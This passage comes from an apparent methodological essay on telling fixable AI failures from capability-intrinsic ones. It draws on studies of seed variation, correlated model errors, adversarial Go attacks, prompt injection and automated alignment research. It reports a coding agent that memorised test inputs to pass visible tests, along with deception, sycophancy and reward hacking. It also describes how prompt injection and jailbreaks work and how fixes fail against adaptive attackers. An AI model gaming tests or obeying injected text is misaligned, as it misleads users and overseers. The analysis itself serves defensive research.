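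Longer tasks also give models more opportunities to pass the tests without meeting the user's needs. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build 30 systems, from a small file reader to an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap between the visible and hidden test scores grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in program size.

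On this fixed set of tasks, stronger models had smaller gaps, though the gaps never reached zero. The gap measures more than deliberate exploitation. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had just memorised the test inputs, but a program written in good faith would also fail the hidden tests if its parts were poorly connected. Weaker models may therefore have larger gaps because they lack skill.

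These measurements suggest that models now have more opportunities to reward hack, because they can do more and people give them longer and harder tasks. The measurements don't show that models' tendency to reward hack rises steadily with capability. Reward hacking may still be hard to remove, since it continues to raise the score, but the trend alone doesn't show that it is capability-intrinsic.

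### What a falling trend shows

A falling failure rate shows that models are improving, which makes it more plausible that better training could fix the failure, but it doesn't show that the rate will reach zero. Suppose four models of increasing size fail 20%, 12%, 8% and 6% of the time. Each drop is half the one before, and if that pattern continues, the rate will never fall below 4%. Someone who had seen only the first two rates might instead expect a fall of 40% at every step, which would bring the rate below 1% after six steps.

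*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that some reward hacking also remained in models that work with images and text. Increasing the model's size and changing the reward each reduced it, but the rate was still 11.9% in a 32-billion-parameter model with the better of two reward designs and clean data.

The investigator should compare the tolerated rate ε with the lowest failure rate the curve seems to approach. If the curve is still falling and has reached ε or is close to it, a somewhat better model may be enough to fix the failure. If the curve flattens above ε, the developer should stop relying on scale and try changing the data or the objective.

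## Compare independently trained models

If only one of several separately trained models of similar capability has a failure, the failure was probably an accident of that model's training, and another training run may avoid it. If they all fail the same way, the cause is probably something they share.

A *common cause* is anything that several models share and that makes them fail alike. Developers and testers can change many common causes without making the models less useful. Models from different companies often have similar architectures and objectives, but they may also have learned from the same web pages or from each other's outputs. Testers may also have given them the same faulty benchmark or the same unusually hard questions.

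The comparison has two levels:

1. Train the same recipe several times and change only the *random seed*, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Measure the failure rate of every copy.
2. Test models from other developers on the same cases. Where two models both fail, record whether they give the same wrong answer.

### Retrain the same recipe

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the last layer. All of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual test.

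The researchers then tried pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66% across the copies. Someone who had trained only one copy could have concluded either that BERT can't tell subjects from objects or that it often can.

By contrast, every copy did poorly on passive sentences. "The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply that the senators helped the managers, but no copy got more than 4% of such pairs right, so a new seed is unlikely to fix this failure. The architecture may not be the cause, though, because all 100 copies also started from the same pretrained weights and learned from the same examples.

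All 100 copies also missed the same 526 of 9,815 questions on the usual test. According to McCoy and colleagues, some of these questions arguably have wrong labels. For example, one expected answer depends on a report that the question's first sentence never mentions.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) explains why copies can differ so much. It calls a training recipe *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary tests but behave differently elsewhere. It contrasts this with a *structural* failure, where the wrong behaviour improves performance on the training data. For example, one skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The same shortcut would help every copy trained on those images, so a structural failure should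 appear with every seed, while a failure due to underspecification should vary between seeds.

A failure can vary in severity with the random seed and still persist across training runs. Researchers trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 with different seeds. On ordinary photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The seed clearly mattered, but even a copy two standard deviations above the average would get only about 25% of the pixelated photographs right.

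On photographs with very low contrast, the copies trained with different seeds averaged 9.1% accuracy. A larger classifier pretrained on many more images averaged 46.2% on the same photographs. A failure that appears with every seed can therefore shrink a lot when the developer changes the model or its training.

If some independently trained copies avoid the failure, the failure is fixable on the second rung of the ladder, because the developer can keep one of those copies. As with prompts, the developer should use one set of cases to choose the copy and another to test it.

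### How many copies to train

If a share q of all training runs would avoid the failure, the chance that n independent runs all show it is (1 − q)ⁿ. With five runs and q at 20%, that chance is 33%, so five failing runs are only weak evidence that the failure is unavoidable. If one run in ten avoids the failure, it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that does. When all 100 runs fail, as with the passive sentences, the 95% upper confidence bound on q is about 3%.

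Differences between copies may also be noise from a small test. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on one task. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. After allowing for the limited number of test questions, the researchers estimated the real variation at 0.21 and 2.08 points. Most of the variation between copies of the smaller model was therefore noise.

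Researchers can check whether the seed mattered by splitting the test cases into two halves. If the copies that do best on one half are only average on the other, the seed probably made little difference.

Few teams can afford to pretrain a large model twice. They can use smaller models instead, or repeat only the post-training from the same pretrained weights, though that can understate how much independently trained models vary. When D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times, the models' reliance on shortcuts varied with the pretraining seed as well as the fine-tuning seed.

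### Agreement between developers' models

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. It uses the published answers of 71 models on the Helm leaderboard and 349 on a Hugging Face leaderboard.

On Helm, when both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random picks would match 33% of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions had more options, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

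More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. In the regression for Helm, expected agreement between two models from different companies is about 60% when both have average accuracy and about 74% when both are one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company adds only 2 points. Accurate models may agree more because they make few ordinary mistakes, so a larger share of their errors falls on questions with a wrong label or a very tempting wrong option.

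The most striking pair on Helm was Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3. They were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, or roughly 3,100, and chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those, all but about four. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. An investigator who treats them as independent counts nearly the same evidence twice, whatever the reason for the agreement.

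Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) found even stronger agreement in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, which tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models failed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The vote still beat the average model, which scored about 75%, so the models did not share all their errors.

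Only five questions were missed by all 15 models, and the researchers suggest a likely cause for each. One question asked about a document that the prompt did not include, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a disputed doctrine. The correct answers to the other two were "both" and "none", and models tended to prefer a concrete option. Only these last two suggest a weakness in the models.

Of the questions that only one model got right, one depended on a court ruling issued after the models' training data ended, and another had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". An operator can supply the missing ruling, and testers can correct the faulty answer option.

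### Tempting answers and hard questions

Picking at random is a poor baseline if one wrong option is much more tempting than the others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (September 2026), Tieman and Markou proposed a measure that allows for this. They had 38 models answer questions from ten benchmarks five times each. For each pair of models, they calculated the *correlated wrong-answer agreement* (CWA). Among pairs of answers where at least one is wrong, CWA is the share where both are the same wrong answer.

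They compare it with the agreement expected by chance:

expected CWA = p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂) × h

κ = (CWA − expected CWA) / (1 − expected CWA)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates, and h is how often two wrong answers from the other 36 models match. If each model is wrong 30% of the time and h is 0.6, the expected CWA is about 0.11. A measured CWA of 0.25 then gives a κ of 0.16, which means the models' agreement is 16% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

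This corrects for tempting answers but not for hard questions. Suppose each model gets 10% of the easy half of the questions wrong and 50% of the hard half. The overall error rate is still 30%. Even if the models err independently on every question, they fail together more often than the formula predicts, because both make most of their errors on the hard half. With h at 0.6, κ is about 0.07.

Tieman and Markou also tried to predict which pairs of models fail together. They compressed the models' answers to open-ended prompts, separately and in pairs, because two texts with similar patterns take less space when compressed together. After they adjusted for the characters each model used, κ averaged 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the least similar.

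The relationship was weak but went in the same direction on all ten benchmarks. An investigator who can test only a few models could use it to choose less similar ones. But even the least similar pairs failed together more often than the baseline predicts.

### The effective number of models

Correlated errors reduce the number of models that count as separate evidence. Suppose n models have errors with the same variance σ², and the errors of every pair have correlation r. The variance of their average error is

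σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

If the models were independent, it would be σ²/n. The correlated models are therefore worth

n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

independent ones.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, so the three models count as about 1.2 independent models (3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77)). Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.77, or about 1.3. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) describes the same kind of ceiling for groups of language models that act as judges.

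Some of that correlation comes from the events rather than the models. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. All three models' errors on an event include the same outcome, so the errors can correlate even when the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose 40% of events happen, and two forecasters independently pick probabilities at random between 0.1 and 0.9. The outcomes have a variance of 0.24, and each forecaster's probabilities have a variance of 0.053. Their errors then correlate at 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.053), or about 0.82.

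The three models forecast much better than these imaginary forecasters, but the correlation of 0.77 still partly reflects how unpredictable the events were. Calculating the correlation separately for events that happened and events that did not would remove the effect of the shared outcome. Spiro suggests three shared causes in the models themselves: overlapping training data, similar post-training on human feedback, and the transformer architecture, but the study does not separate their effects.

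The calculation also goes wrong if it uses the models' answers instead of their errors. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) concluded that five models were worth about 1.6 independent evaluations, based on how much their votes varied. But five models that were always right would vote identically, and this method would count them as one.

A few extreme cases can inflate the correlation too. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough numerical estimates. Their average errors on each question correlated at 0.83, but at only 0.64 to 0.67 when the researchers limited the influence of extreme values. By the formula, the 15 models are equivalent to 1.2 independent models at a correlation of 0.83, and to about 1.5 at the lower values. Removing the suspicious 5.5% of questions changed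 the average error on each question by only 5.3%, so faulty reference answers were not the main cause of the correlation. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others.

Even an accurate r does not identify the common cause. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) represents a model's tendency to err on a question as

Z = √r × U + √(1 − r) × ξ

where all the models share U, and ξ is specific to one model. In this formula r is the correlation between these tendencies, which need not equal the correlation between right-or-wrong results. U could represent shared training data, a wrong label or a limit of the architecture, and all three could produce the same correlation.

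### Shared bugs in independent programs

The shared cause of a failure can be an ordinary bug that several programmers introduce independently. Some engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and combining the versions' outputs by vote. This works well only if the versions rarely fail on the same input.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other, then ran every version on one million random inputs.

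Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results more than 99.9% of the time. But several programs failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed together. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked them which parts of the problem were hardest.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents in three programming languages. At least two programs failed on 429 of the million inputs, compared with an expected 115 if the programs had failed independently. Using different agents did not remove the overlap. Of the 158 pairs in which the programs came from different agents and both failed at least once, 87 had programs that failed on exactly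 the same inputs.

Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometry error. The specification required them to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which means finding the smallest circle that contains the points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than necessary. A programmer can correct the error by handling such triangles separately.

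The failure recurred across companies, models and programming languages, but it was easy to repair. Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed, including all the accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex.

Voting helped despite the shared mistake. Groups of three programs failed on 131 inputs on average, compared with 387 for single programs. If the programs had failed independently, groups would have failed on fewer than one input on average.

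### Change one shared thing at a time

When models from several developers share a failure, as several Go-playing systems once did, collecting more examples of it does little to explain it. The investigator needs to compare models that differ in one suspected cause and as little else as possible.

The easiest step is to check the failing questions, supply any missing documents and write new questions of the same kind. If the failure remains, the investigator can vary the training data, tokenizer, architecture and objective. The experiments on counting letters and multiplying numbers include an example of each: fine-tuning on labelled letter counts, converting a model to process text as bytes, replacing a transformer with a network that uses only neighbouring cells, and adding a loss for the running sum.

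Such comparisons need a control. For instance, converting a model to operate on bytes also involves more training, so the original model needs the same additional training before the investigator compares the two.

If a failure disappears after a change to the data and the model keeps its useful capability, the failure was not intrinsic to the objective or the architecture. If it persists through large changes to the data but disappears with a new objective, the old objective was probably part of the cause, especially if someone had predicted the failure from that objective. A failure that persists through all four changes is more likely to be intrinsic to the task.

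Comparing commercial models rarely provides such clear evidence. Most are transformers trained to predict web text, and they differ in many undisclosed ways. Investigators will often have to train small models themselves, and the results may not carry over to large ones.

A good first step is therefore to look for a model that avoids the failure and is otherwise about as capable. One such model shows that the capability does not require the failure, no matter how many other models fail. Its training data and methods, if the developer has published them, also suggest what to change first.

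## Apply a targeted fix and try to make the failure return

Once a comparison between models suggests a cause, a developer can change that cause and see whether the failure goes away. A change meant to remove one named failure mode is a *targeted mitigation*. It will usually seem to work on the cases that prompted it, because the developer had those cases in mind while making it. The developer can learn more by deliberately trying to make the failure return.

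### Four retests

The investigator sets the tolerated failure rate and then runs four tests in order:

1. Original cases. Repeat the prompts that exposed the failure. If the model still fails, the fix did not work. If it passes, it may have memorised these cases.
2. Fresh cases of the same kind. Use cases that the developer did not see while working on the fix. If the failure returns, the model only memorised the original cases.
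3. *Adaptive retest*. Give someone who knows how the fix works a fixed budget, and ask them to make the failure return. If they succeed, the fix is a narrow patch that covers some forms of the failure and leaves others open.
4. Further training. Continue training the model on unrelated material, as the next update would, and repeat the first three tests. If the failure returns, the fix probably suppressed it, which means that the weights could still produce the behaviour. If the failure stays away, the fix has probably removed it.

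No published standard prescribes this sequence. In the fourth test, the new material must not contain examples of the failure, since these could train the failure back into the model. If the fix supplied a missing skill, the failure's return is also ambiguous, because models can lose skills they had properly learned.

The second and third tests can give very different results. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attacking program trained to fool a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. At first, its attacks succeeded 91.2% of the time. Retraining the network on such attacks cut the same attacker's success rate to 16.2%. But a new attacker, trained from scratch against the repaired network, found a different weak point.

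How much an adaptive retest reveals depends on the strength of the attack. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) compares several ways of provoking a game-playing model into an illegal move. The method that steered directly towards illegal moves was always the strongest, usually by a wide margin. Another did about as well as playing random moves, so a model that withstands it has barely been tested.

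The investigator should run the attacker on the unrepaired model first. If it can't find the known failure there, not finding it in the repaired model is little evidence that the fix worked. The report should also state how much computing power the attacker used and whether it could see the model's weights, because more of either might have changed the result.

### Superhuman Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns mostly by playing against itself. It chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible sequences of future moves. Researchers measure the amount of search in *visits* per move.

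*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo. The program gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, and KataGo fails to defend the ring in time. This "cyclic" attack won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo that used 4,096 visits. Amateurs can beat the attacking program, and one of the researchers learned to carry out the attack without a computer.

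The attack also worked against separately trained programs, including ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero. The researchers explain on their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, that the attack was harder to fix than an earlier weakness involving passes, which they patched by hand.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- Example positions. From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its practice games from positions containing such rings. The share was 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent.
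- Repeated attack and defence. The researchers trained KataGo against the attacker, trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and went through this cycle nine times. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself.
- A new architecture. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. The researchers trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

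Both kinds of extra training worked against attacks KataGo had already encountered. A May 2023 version, trained for several months on example positions, beat the original attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games without using search. In the nine-cycle defence, KataGo quickly learned to beat each attacker more than 95% of the time at 256 visits.

New attackers did much better:

| Defence | New attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
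|---|---|---|---|
| Example positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Example positions, December 2023 | Same attacker | 65,536 | 27% |
| Example positions, December 2023 | "Gift", not cyclic | 512 | 91% |
| More example positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine cycles | Cyclic, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine cycles | Cyclic, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
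| Nine cycles | Same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' shorter account of the work. All these searches use strong settings, since the December 2023 network needs only about 64 visits to play at a superhuman level.

The results for the nine-cycle defence show that a retest can mislead. An investigator who tested it only with the separately trained attacker at 4,096 visits would have seen the attacker win 4% of games and might have declared the defence a success. The last attacker in the series won 42% of games against the same network at 16 times as many visits. It also beat three earlier versions of KataGo that had seemed hard to beat. Tseng and colleagues concluded that training had stalled for the attackers trained against those versions, and that the versions were no more robust.

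The defences made attacks less reliable and made them require more computing. Even so, the separately trained attacker needed less than 5% of the computing used for the defended network, and the last attacker in the series needed 26%.

The transformer had the same weakness as the convolutional networks, and at 512 visits it lost 2.5% of games even to the original attacker, which had never trained against it. This counts against the suggestion by KataGo's developer that convolutional networks learn to judge groups by a local rule that breaks down on large rings. Tseng and colleagues concluded that convolution was not the cause, though they did not rule out that a much deeper transformer or another architecture would solve the problem. They suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that only plays against copies of itself may never explore such positions.

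The developer, David Wu, later gave a similar explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*. Positions with rings vary in the size of the ring, the state of the group inside and many other respects, but they rarely occur in self-play. The network therefore has too little data to learn them well, and each attacker finds one or two of many remaining flaws. If he is right, each defence filled only a small part of a gap in the training data, and much more varied data might fill the rest. He offered this explanation after seeing the attacks, but it fits the finding that most of the new attacks were variants of the old one.

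In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The attack is evidence that KataGo has other weaknesses, but investigators should count it separately because it is not a return of the cyclic failure. Before the adaptive retest begins, they should write down what would count as the same failure.

The Go experiments also did not include the fourth test. Each new version of KataGo beat all the earlier attackers, but its training data still included games against them, so nobody knows whether the defence would have lasted without those games.

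Later work has not settled whether the weakness remains. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists such exploits among the imperfections of Go programs, but cites earlier papers for them. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top player, beat KataGo 2–1, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). He had a two-stone head start and won the deciding game by concentrating on territory, so the match does not show whether KataGo is still vulnerable to rings.

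### Prompt injection

Prompt injection happens when a model obeys text it was only meant to read. The text can be as simple as a line in a CV addressed to the recruiter's AI model. The argument that this failure will last is based more on how models work than on repeated failed fixes.

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre set out that case in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker enters text in a web form and the database runs it as part of a command. Programmers can prevent this with *parameterised queries*, which pass the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

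A language model has no such separation. It receives the developer's instructions and the untrusted document as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. Developers can train a model to give priority to their instructions, mark which parts of the prompt are data, or try to detect attacks. David C argues that all these defences try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none. He concludes that there is a good chance prompt injection will never be mitigated as fully as SQL injection.

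This is a derivation from the architecture, so it has the same strengths and limits as a derivation from the training objective. It gives good reason to expect that no amount of training will guarantee a failure rate of zero. It does not rule out a small one, and David C himself recommends some defences that make attacks harder.

A low failure rate may still be too high when someone is trying to cause the failure. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The tolerated rate ε therefore has to allow for repeated attempts. David C is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can keep rewording the same request. An adaptive retest would show that such a filter is a narrow patch.

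The argument also applies only to models that read everything as one sequence. A future architecture might keep instructions and data apart. The separation probably wouldn't be as strict as in a database, which can store a sentence without interpreting it, because a model has to interpret a document to summarise it.

Some system designers put the separation outside the model instead. David C recommends this approach and credits Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich with one of the first major publications on it. He also quotes a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no access to private files or privileged tools. Ordinary code enforces the restriction, so the model cannot lift it even when confused.

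The two positions are compatible because they concern different failures. Following instructions found in an email may be a permanent failure of models with current architectures, but sending private files to a stranger can be a fixable defect in the system around the model.

The second failure is also easier to test. The investigator can replace the model with a simple program that requests the most harmful available action at every step, then check that the surrounding code blocks each request. This assumes the worst about the model, so the result does not depend on how skilled the attacker is.

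External separation helps less when the harm is in the model's answer. A model that scores CVs can do damage without tools, because a wrong score is what the dishonest applicant wants. The recruiter would have to check the scores another way. David C advises that a language model may be the wrong choice if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

### Ten failures and an automated researcher

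In August 2026, by contrast, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reported improvements on all ten failures chosen for the study, including deception, prompt injection, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did the research. The earlier *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described a system that automated repairs for sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to comply with a harmful request.

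For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes and received a score. They could not use benchmark data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

Chen and colleagues chose failures in a way that favoured ones training could improve. They picked widely studied failures with public benchmarks, then looked for a model with plenty of room to improve on each. They excluded any model that scored below 5% on a relevant benchmark, because it might lack the ability the benchmark required. These are sensible choices for testing automated research, but success on all ten failures does not mean that most AI failures are fixable.

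Success meant closing part of the gap between the original score and a perfect one:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, while an ordinary average would give it 60%. This scoring discouraged fixes that worked on only one benchmark.

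According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. If the original model failed 40% of the time on a benchmark, closing 26% of the gap would leave a failure rate of about 30%, and closing 96% would leave 1.6%. A failure described as "mitigated" may therefore be almost gone or only modestly reduced.

The fixes did well on new cases. For each failure, Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden from the agents, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. They also used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents conversations to provoke the failure and another grades the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. In these tests, the repaired models did better on almost every failure.

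But the Petri audits also showed that much of the deception remained. The agents closed about 85% of the gap on the deception benchmarks, averaged over several runs. In the audits, though, the winning method still scored 5.7 for deception, compared with 8.1 for one of the worst methods on the leaderboard (lower is better). A method from the middle of the leaderboard did just as well as the winner. The improvement was much larger for prompt injection, where the corresponding scores were 2.1 and 7.8.

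Another experiment produced a narrow fix. When the agents could see scores from only one prompt-injection benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and −11.9% on the other, meaning the model got worse on the second. The fix would have looked successful if it had been tested only on the first benchmark.

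Neither the hidden benchmarks nor Petri was an adaptive retest. Petri's auditor was told to create new scenarios for the named failure, but it was not told how the fix worked or asked to defeat it. The jailbreak tests used stored attacks, and the Go results show that a defence can do well against a fixed attack and still lose to a new one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The study therefore rules out simple memorisation, but it doesn't show whether the fix removed the failure, suppressed it or broadly patched it.

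To check for side effects, Chen and colleagues tested every model on general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following. They rejected a method only if its 95% confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the original model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a method's score usually had to drop by more than 11 to 13 percentage points for the method to be rejected. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, but never by enough to disqualify one.

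In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more realistic model to repair. The best data closed 65% of the gap in Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 was working directly to improve the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

Broad audits can also miss serious problems. Anthropic reported in its assessment of several cybersecurity incidents that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment that severe, and it has since added tests for those behaviours. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) similarly warns that automated research may produce convincing results with errors that neither people nor AI agents notice.

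### How many failed fixes justify "intrinsic"

Failed fixes are evidence that a failure is intrinsic, but they can't prove it. The more the fixes differ from each other, the stronger the evidence.

Suppose an investigator thinks a failure is equally likely to be fixable or intrinsic, and that each approach would have a 20% chance of success if it were fixable. If ten independent approaches fail, the odds that the failure is fixable fall to

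0.8¹⁰ : 1 ≈ 0.107 : 1

which is a probability of about 10%. But if the ten attempts are versions of one idea that succeed or fail together, the odds fall only to 0.8 : 1, or 44%. Ten versions of one idea are close to a single attempt.

The result also depends on the 20% chance that each approach would fix a fixable failure. If that chance were only 2%, ten independent failed attempts would still leave a 45% probability that the failure is fixable. The best guide to this chance is how often the same methods have fixed comparable failures. A method that has never fixed any failure is a poor test of whether one is intrinsic.

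Many attempted fixes can amount to only a few ideas, and if they all fail, that is evidence against only those ideas. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study produced 1,601 methods, but 98% of those for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The researchers sorted the jailbreak methods into eight families and measured how evenly the agents used them. By the second half of the runs, the methods were only as varied as if they had been split evenly among about 1.3 families.

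The quality of the attempted fixes matters as much as their variety. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea and could not revise it after seeing a result. For three of the seven failures, none of their ideas both passed the capability check and scored above zero, but within days the agents had found methods that did. It would therefore have been wrong to conclude from the researchers' results that those three failures were intrinsic.

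A failed fix deserves weight if:

- it made the change it was meant to make, for example by working on the original cases;
- the developer had enough computing and at least one chance to revise it;
- it differed in kind from the other attempts, such as a new objective instead of more data;
- the same failure mode returned, not a new one.

By this standard, the three Go defences amount to roughly two ideas, since two trained KataGo on attacks and the third changed the architecture. All three kept self-play as the main training method. Tseng and colleagues list approaches they did not try, including training against a varied population of opponents and updating the defence while attackers are still learning. They also point out that Go involves no fundamental trade-off between playing well in general and resisting attacks. The evidence shows that the cyclic weakness survived two kinds of defence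 at the budgets tested, but it does not show that the weakness is intrinsic.

The case that prompt injection is intrinsic to current architectures is better, because an explanation of how models read text predicts that fixes will keep falling short. Failed fixes are stronger evidence when such an explanation predicted them. Without a predictive explanation, the investigator should name the methods that failed, the budget and the rung of the ladder.

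When every attempt so far has used the same idea, the next should use a different one, even if it seems less promising. Chen and colleagues tried this by letting agents train models only with methods that an AI judge rated as surprising. The resulting fix for power seeking did much better in Petri audits than the original fix, but the new fix for sycophancy did worse.

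## Measure what removing the failure costs in capability

A fix can pass every retest and still remove something users need. For example, a model that ignores every document is immune to prompt injection in documents but can't summarise them. This loss distinguishes a capability-intrinsic failure from a fixable one, so measuring it is the most direct of the five tests. Growth with capability, recurrence across models and failed repairs are only indirect evidence.

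### Draw the trade-off curve

The *trade-off curve* gives the lowest failure rate that developers can reach at each level of useful capability. To estimate it:

1. Choose a measure of capability that covers whatever the fix is most likely to damage. If the fix makes a model refuse more, the measure should include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.
2. Set the tolerated failure rate ε and the tolerated loss δ.
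3. Apply one fix at several strengths, for example with more and more training examples, and plot the failure rate against capability.
4. Repeat this with a different kind of fix and compare the two curves.

Suppose a model fails on 20% of requests and scores 80 points for capability. A developer tries two methods at three strengths each:

| Failure rate reached | Capability left with method A | Capability left with method B |
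|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76 | 79 |
| 5% | 70 | 78 |
| 2% | 60 | 74 |

Making method A stronger moves the model along one curve, reducing both failures and capability at each step. Method B shifts the whole curve, leaving more capability at every failure rate. Suppose ε is 5% and δ is 3 points. Someone who had tried only method A would call the failure intrinsic, since reaching a 5% failure rate lowers capability by 10 points. But the failure is fixable, because method B reaches 5% with a loss of 2 points.

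Random refusal is a useful baseline. A model that refuses half of all requests at random makes half as many errors and gives half as many good answers. A fix that does no better than this hasn't separated the failure from the capability.

### Adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that image classifiers are vulnerable to them because they rely on patterns that people can't see but that do predict the label. The researchers call these patterns non-robust features because a tiny change to the picture can reverse them.

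They tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training picture slightly until a standard classifier assigned it to another, randomly chosen class, and then gave the picture that wrong label. A photograph that still looked like a dog might now be labeled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

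Visible features may have contributed a little to that result. In a second version, every picture of a given class got the same wrong label, so the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new classifier still got 43.7% right, so the invisible patterns must carry information about the label.

If a classifier needs these patterns to do well on ordinary pictures, making it robust means giving up useful evidence. But some adversarial examples have other causes, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights. Developers may be able to remove those without losing accuracy.

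### Must robustness cost accuracy?

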